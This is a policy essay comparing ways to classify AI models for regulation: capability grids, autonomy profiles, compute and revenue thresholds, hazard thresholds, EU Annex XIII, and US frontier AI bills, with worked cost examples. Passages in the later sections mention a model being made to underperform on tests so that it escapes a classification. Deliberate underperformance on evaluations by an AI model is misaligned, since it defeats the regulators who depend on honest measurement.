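*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a grid whose rows are levels of performance compared with people and whose two columns are "narrow" and "general". A model is "emerging" if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, "competent" at the median of skilled adults, "expert" at their 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at their 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The paper classed ChatGPT as emerging in the general column and AlphaFold as superhuman in the narrow one.

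An official would need test results for the model and for skilled adults to place the model in one cell of the grid. Morris and colleagues designed the grid to track progress towards AGI, so a legislature would have to decide which duties apply to each cell. For instance, it could require documentation for every model in the general column, and outside testing for models rated "expert" or above in either column.

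The grid suits Article 3(63) better than the JRC study's threshold of 4.0 in one respect, because it allows a weak model to count as general. But it grades only performance and still sorts breadth into two columns, narrow and general. An official would need a list of task kinds to choose between them, and the European definition doesn't provide one.

A system's breadth and performance don't show how freely it acts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents on four dimensions: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (the ability to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Its autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from a human doing all the driving to full automation.

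"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" profiles AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. The car drives without a person directing it, but driving is all it can do. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but could not act outside the conversation. A law based on breadth alone would put the heavier duties on the chatbot, although the car can kill someone directly.

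Oversight is the duty that follows most naturally from such a profile. An agent that carries out a fixed workflow may need little, while one that acts independently may need safety checks and monitoring. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that treating both alike creates "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". However, an agent's autonomy and efficacy depend on the permissions a customer gives it. The same model could answer emails in one company and pay invoices in another, so these profiles suit rules for the company that deploys an agent better than rules for the model's developer.

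Four dimensions with five grades each would give 625 possible profiles, too many for a legislature to write separate duties for each. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, avoids this problem by sorting systems according to how many of three properties they are strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

- A system that is weak in all three has no special duties.
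- One strength brings duties that depend on the system's risk and use.
- With two, the developer has to register the system and, before deployment, get approval for a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, backed by independent audits.
- With all three, the developer needs government approval before training starts.

Above these tiers, Aguirre would prohibit any training run of more than 10^27 FLOP until governments agree internationally to lift the cap. In November 2026, David Sacks put the leading models at about that level, so a cap that was once higher than any developer's training runs would now restrict the largest developers.

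A protein model that is outstanding in its own field would at least reach the tier for one strength. But the rule needs a threshold for "strong" for each property. An official who was unsure whether a chatbot with modest abilities was strong in generality would again have to draw a line between narrow and general AI, and that decision would determine whether registration and an audit were required.

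### Thresholds for each hazard

Developers of the most advanced models already use another kind of grading in their own safety frameworks. Each developer names a hazard, describes a capability that would make it serious, tests its models for that capability, and commits to protections once a model has it. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has two levels for hazards such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on frontier rules that centre on such frameworks.

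The official, or for now the company, judges a model by its test results for one danger at a time. A model can be over the threshold for biology and far below the one for cyberattacks, and the protections differ accordingly. The thresholds don't depend on how general the model is, so a legislature could apply the same ones to a design tool that handles only protein sequences.

The tests are the weak point. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another external study for the JRC, reports that cybersecurity tests are fairly mature but that tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a very specific point, and many contain questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. Fixed questions may also miss harms that appear only over a long interaction or only when a skilled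 attacker elicits them, so Vanschoren wants human experts to attack the models too.

Another weakness is that companies choose the thresholds themselves. A legislature could set them instead, but it would have to say how much help with a pathogen is too much, and publishing a precise answer might tell an attacker what to look for.

### The European list of criteria

The AI Act's upper tier already combines several measures. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex lists seven:

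- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its effect on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
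- the number of registered end-users

The result is still a yes or no, and a yes brings all the duties of the upper tier. The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a provider can't predict how the Commission would treat a model with few parameters and many users.

Reach is the most useful addition to a single line. The number of business customers is a direct, if crude, measure of how far a flaw in a shared model could spread. But nobody knows a model's reach before release, and a provider could cross the line two years later without having changed the model.

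The mention of biological sequences at most partly solves the problem of protein models, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

Vanschoren proposes two triggers for the upper tier, one for capability and one for results on safety benchmarks, alongside a separate criterion for reach. He uses two triggers because high capability and high risk don't always occur together. A model below the frontier on general tests might still help someone plan a cyberattack. Because the safety tests are expensive, developers would run them only on models that pass a capability threshold or that someone intends to use in a high-risk field.

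This shortcut partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger, which is meant to catch mediocre but dangerous models. Such a model would fail the capability screen and get the safety tests only if its provider declared a high-risk use. Running a quick version of each hazard test on every model would fit the argument better.

### Rules for the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating an AI developer once it spends some very large sum on AI research and development. The rules would then cover how the company manages risk across its work, including models it never releases.

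A rule based on a company's spending avoids some of the problems with training compute. If a company trains a huge model in-house and sells a small one trained on its outputs, its accounts include the cost of both. The rule also exempts small firms without any need to argue about their models. Anthropic's proposed standards similarly apply to a "covered AI company", which would have to identify the models its safety framework covers.

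A company's spending is a good sign that it may build the most capable models in the world, but not that any given model is general or dangerous. If a small team can build a hazardous biological tool for a few hundred thousand dollars, a rule based on company spending won't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal targets frontier AI, so this gap is less a flaw than a reason not to use the proposal for everything.

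### What the bills in Congress would cover

Three bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July combines four kinds of line. It takes over California's definition of a foundation model word for word, including the undefined phrase "designed for generality of output", along with California's line of 10^26 operations for frontier models. The bill then sorts developers by money, over the previous 36 months and together with their affiliates:

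| Developer | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a verifier that the government licenses |

Finally, a large developer has to state the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and to use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. Under the bill, the company still chooses these hazard thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the regulator sets for the framework.

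A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years but kept its models in-house and sold almost nothing would therefore have neither of the duties in the table, even though a safety framework should cover powerful models that only their developer uses. An earlier discussion draft was looser still. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would not have counted a company with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer.

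The bill is also less of a company-based rule than it appears, because the framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. It would not have to cover a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, even if a very large developer released it.

Under the July text, the regulator reviews the figures at least every two years and can raise them but not lower them. It must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training. Those instructions conflict if a capability that once took 10^26 operations later takes 2 × 10^25, because the sensible change would be to lower the figure, which only Congress could do.

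Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues reported that month that it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and makes the federal rules a minimum. The July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to check California's compute and revenue thresholds as well as the federal ones.

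Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would set safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence", with civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors. Neither announcement contains a definition that a developer could apply to a model. "Most advanced" and "most dangerous" would also describe different models if a cheap biological tool proved more hazardous than the best chatbot.

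The SAFE AI Act contains an unusual graded rule. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on growth needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, which the Epoch index, for one, can't provide. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to write and check.

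The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an older bill, came closest to treating breadth and hazard as separate reasons for regulation. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, among others. Covering both kinds of model is a good idea, but the shared threshold was a thousand times the one that President Biden's order set for biological models, and would in practice have left most of them out.

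### One model under several designs

Suppose a company with thirty employees and $8 million in revenue sells an AI laboratory assistant to university biologists. Training the model took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It takes instructions in text and scores 3.1, 2.8, 2.4 and 1.6 in the JRC study's four domains. It can run experiments on robotic equipment for a week unsupervised. In tests, it helped beginners fix failed virus experiments much better than a search engine did.

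| Design | What the official looks at | Result | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute line | 6 × 10^22 FLOP, text output | Below 10^23 | None, unless the Commission establishes significant generality |
| Domain count | Three of four scores above 2 | General-purpose | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| Aguirre's tiers | Strong autonomy, modest intelligence, arguable generality | One strength or two | Checks that depend on use, or registration, a safety case and audits |
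| Hazard thresholds | Biology above the line, cyberattacks below it | Biological hazard | Restricted access, protection against misuse, secure storage of the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Compute far below 10^26, small revenue | Not covered | None |

Only the hazard thresholds lead directly to protection against the danger that matters most here. But they wouldn't help a hospital that wants to build on the model learn that it is bad at calculations. The hospital would need the documentation that comes with general-purpose status.

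Small changes affect the rows differently. If the company trained the model for twice as long without changing its abilities, only the first row would change. If it sold the model without the connection to the robots, the model would no longer be strong in autonomy and would drop a tier in Aguirre's scheme, but it could still give a beginner the same advice about viruses.

### Whether a bright line is fairer

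There are good arguments for a single fixed line. It offers the certainty, early notice and low cost that have kept training compute in use, and it treats companies equally. Two companies with the same number get the same result, while a scheme that relies on judgement may favour the one with better lawyers or friendlier relations with the regulator. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, takes a similar approach. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would make federal testing mandatory for any developer whose systems cross a defined compute threshold.

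Grading creates more arbitrary cut-offs, though its supporters often present it as a way to avoid them. A scheme with five tiers has four lines, each as arbitrary as the single line they replace. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains at least seven figures that affect who is covered or what counts as a catastrophe: the compute line, two revenue lines, two spending lines, 50 people killed or seriously injured, and $1 billion in damage.

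A calculation shows what a legislature gains and loses by adding lines. Suppose models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 5, measurement error can shift a score by up to 0.1, and the full set of duties costs a provider $400,000 a year.

| | One line | Four lines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models within 0.1 of a line | 4% | 16% |
| Cost that depends on the error | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Average amount at stake per model | $16,000 | $16,000 |

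Adding lines leaves the average amount at stake unchanged but spreads it over more providers. A wrong result does less harm to the provider it affects, and a provider gains less by making a model fail a few items on purpose. A legal challenge that costs $150,000 would be worth bringing over a single line but not over any one of the four. There may therefore be fewer disputes, but some errors will stand because correcting them isn't worth the expense.

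All this assumes that duties come in degrees. Audits can be more or less frequent, and security can be more or less strict. But the ordinary European duties leave little to grade, because a summary of training content either exists or doesn't. The calculation also doesn't apply to Aguirre's top tier, where a developer that crosses the cap loses the right to train the model.

A compute line makes most sense for a class with hundreds of providers and light duties, because many of the errors that individual judgements would prevent are too small to justify the effort. At the frontier, the possible harm is large and there are few enough companies to examine one by one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessments could be faster and more independent than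 those of a new private assessment industry.

### A cheap screen followed by a measured profile

A regulator can combine the two approaches by first applying a simple screen, such as compute and output type, to every model. A provider that disagrees with the result can then ask for a measured profile to rebut the classification. The European rules already include such a screen but lack an agreed test for measuring the profile.

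Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 200 are general. The screen flags 170 of the general models, misses the other 30, and wrongly flags 50 narrow models. Suppose also that each profile costs $20,000 and is always right.

| Approach | Profiles | Cost | General models missed | Narrow models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0 | $0 | 30 | 50 |
| Screen and right to rebut | 50 | $1 million | 30 | 0 |
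| The same, plus 70 text models just below the line | 120 | $2.4 million | 10 | 0 |
| Profile every model | 1,000 | $20 million | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the flaw in relying only on a right to rebut. Providers use it to get out of the class and never to get in, so it corrects only wrongful inclusions. The regulator has to start some of the tests itself to find the missed models. The third row assumes that 20 of the 30 missed models are among the 70 just below the line. If the regulator instead tested 70 models chosen at random from the 780 that the screen left out, it would find about three of the 30.

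Some of the 170 providers whose models are general would also challenge the classification. To discourage this, the regulator could charge for the test and refund the fee if the provider wins. It should also run the test itself, since a provider could make its model underperform. Advertising is useful evidence too, because a company that sells its model for forty kinds of office work will struggle to argue that the model can do only one.

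Hazards need a separate screen, since this one would not flag a protein model. The hazard screen could reasonably start with training data. A developer knows before training whether it is using large collections of viral sequences, and using them could trigger a biological test regardless of the model's breadth or compute. The laboratory assistant in the earlier example would then need two tests, one to determine its documentation duties and one to determine its safeguards.

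### How the designs compare in practice

The ratings below use the five workability criteria. They are rough, and they leave out accuracy.

| Design | Early | Simple | Verifiable | Hard to game | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single compute line | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
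| Aguirre's tiers | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Hazard thresholds | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Company rules | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Annex XIII | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Screen, profile and rebuttal | Good for most models | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

Company rules have the best ratings, mainly because accountants already check revenue and spending. Workability isn't enough, though, since the accounts don't show what a model can do. Annex XIII does well against gaming and badly on simplicity because a provider that keeps one figure low still faces six other criteria and can't tell which of them the Commission will rely on.

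The mixed design lasts better than a compute threshold alone because the profile can stay the same while the threshold changes. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the regulator can lower the threshold and use a sample of profiles to check that the new one separates models about as well as the old one did, which it couldn't do with compute alone.

Hazard thresholds could last longer than their rating suggests. The threshold "can help a beginner produce a known pathogen" will still describe a dangerous capability in ten years, but the questions that test for it will leak or become too easy. Vanschoren describes one partial remedy, a set of safety tests called AI Luminate that keeps some of its prompts private.

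The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for assessment before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. A screen that takes little work to apply helps, because the agency can save its testers for the models where their results would change a provider's duties.
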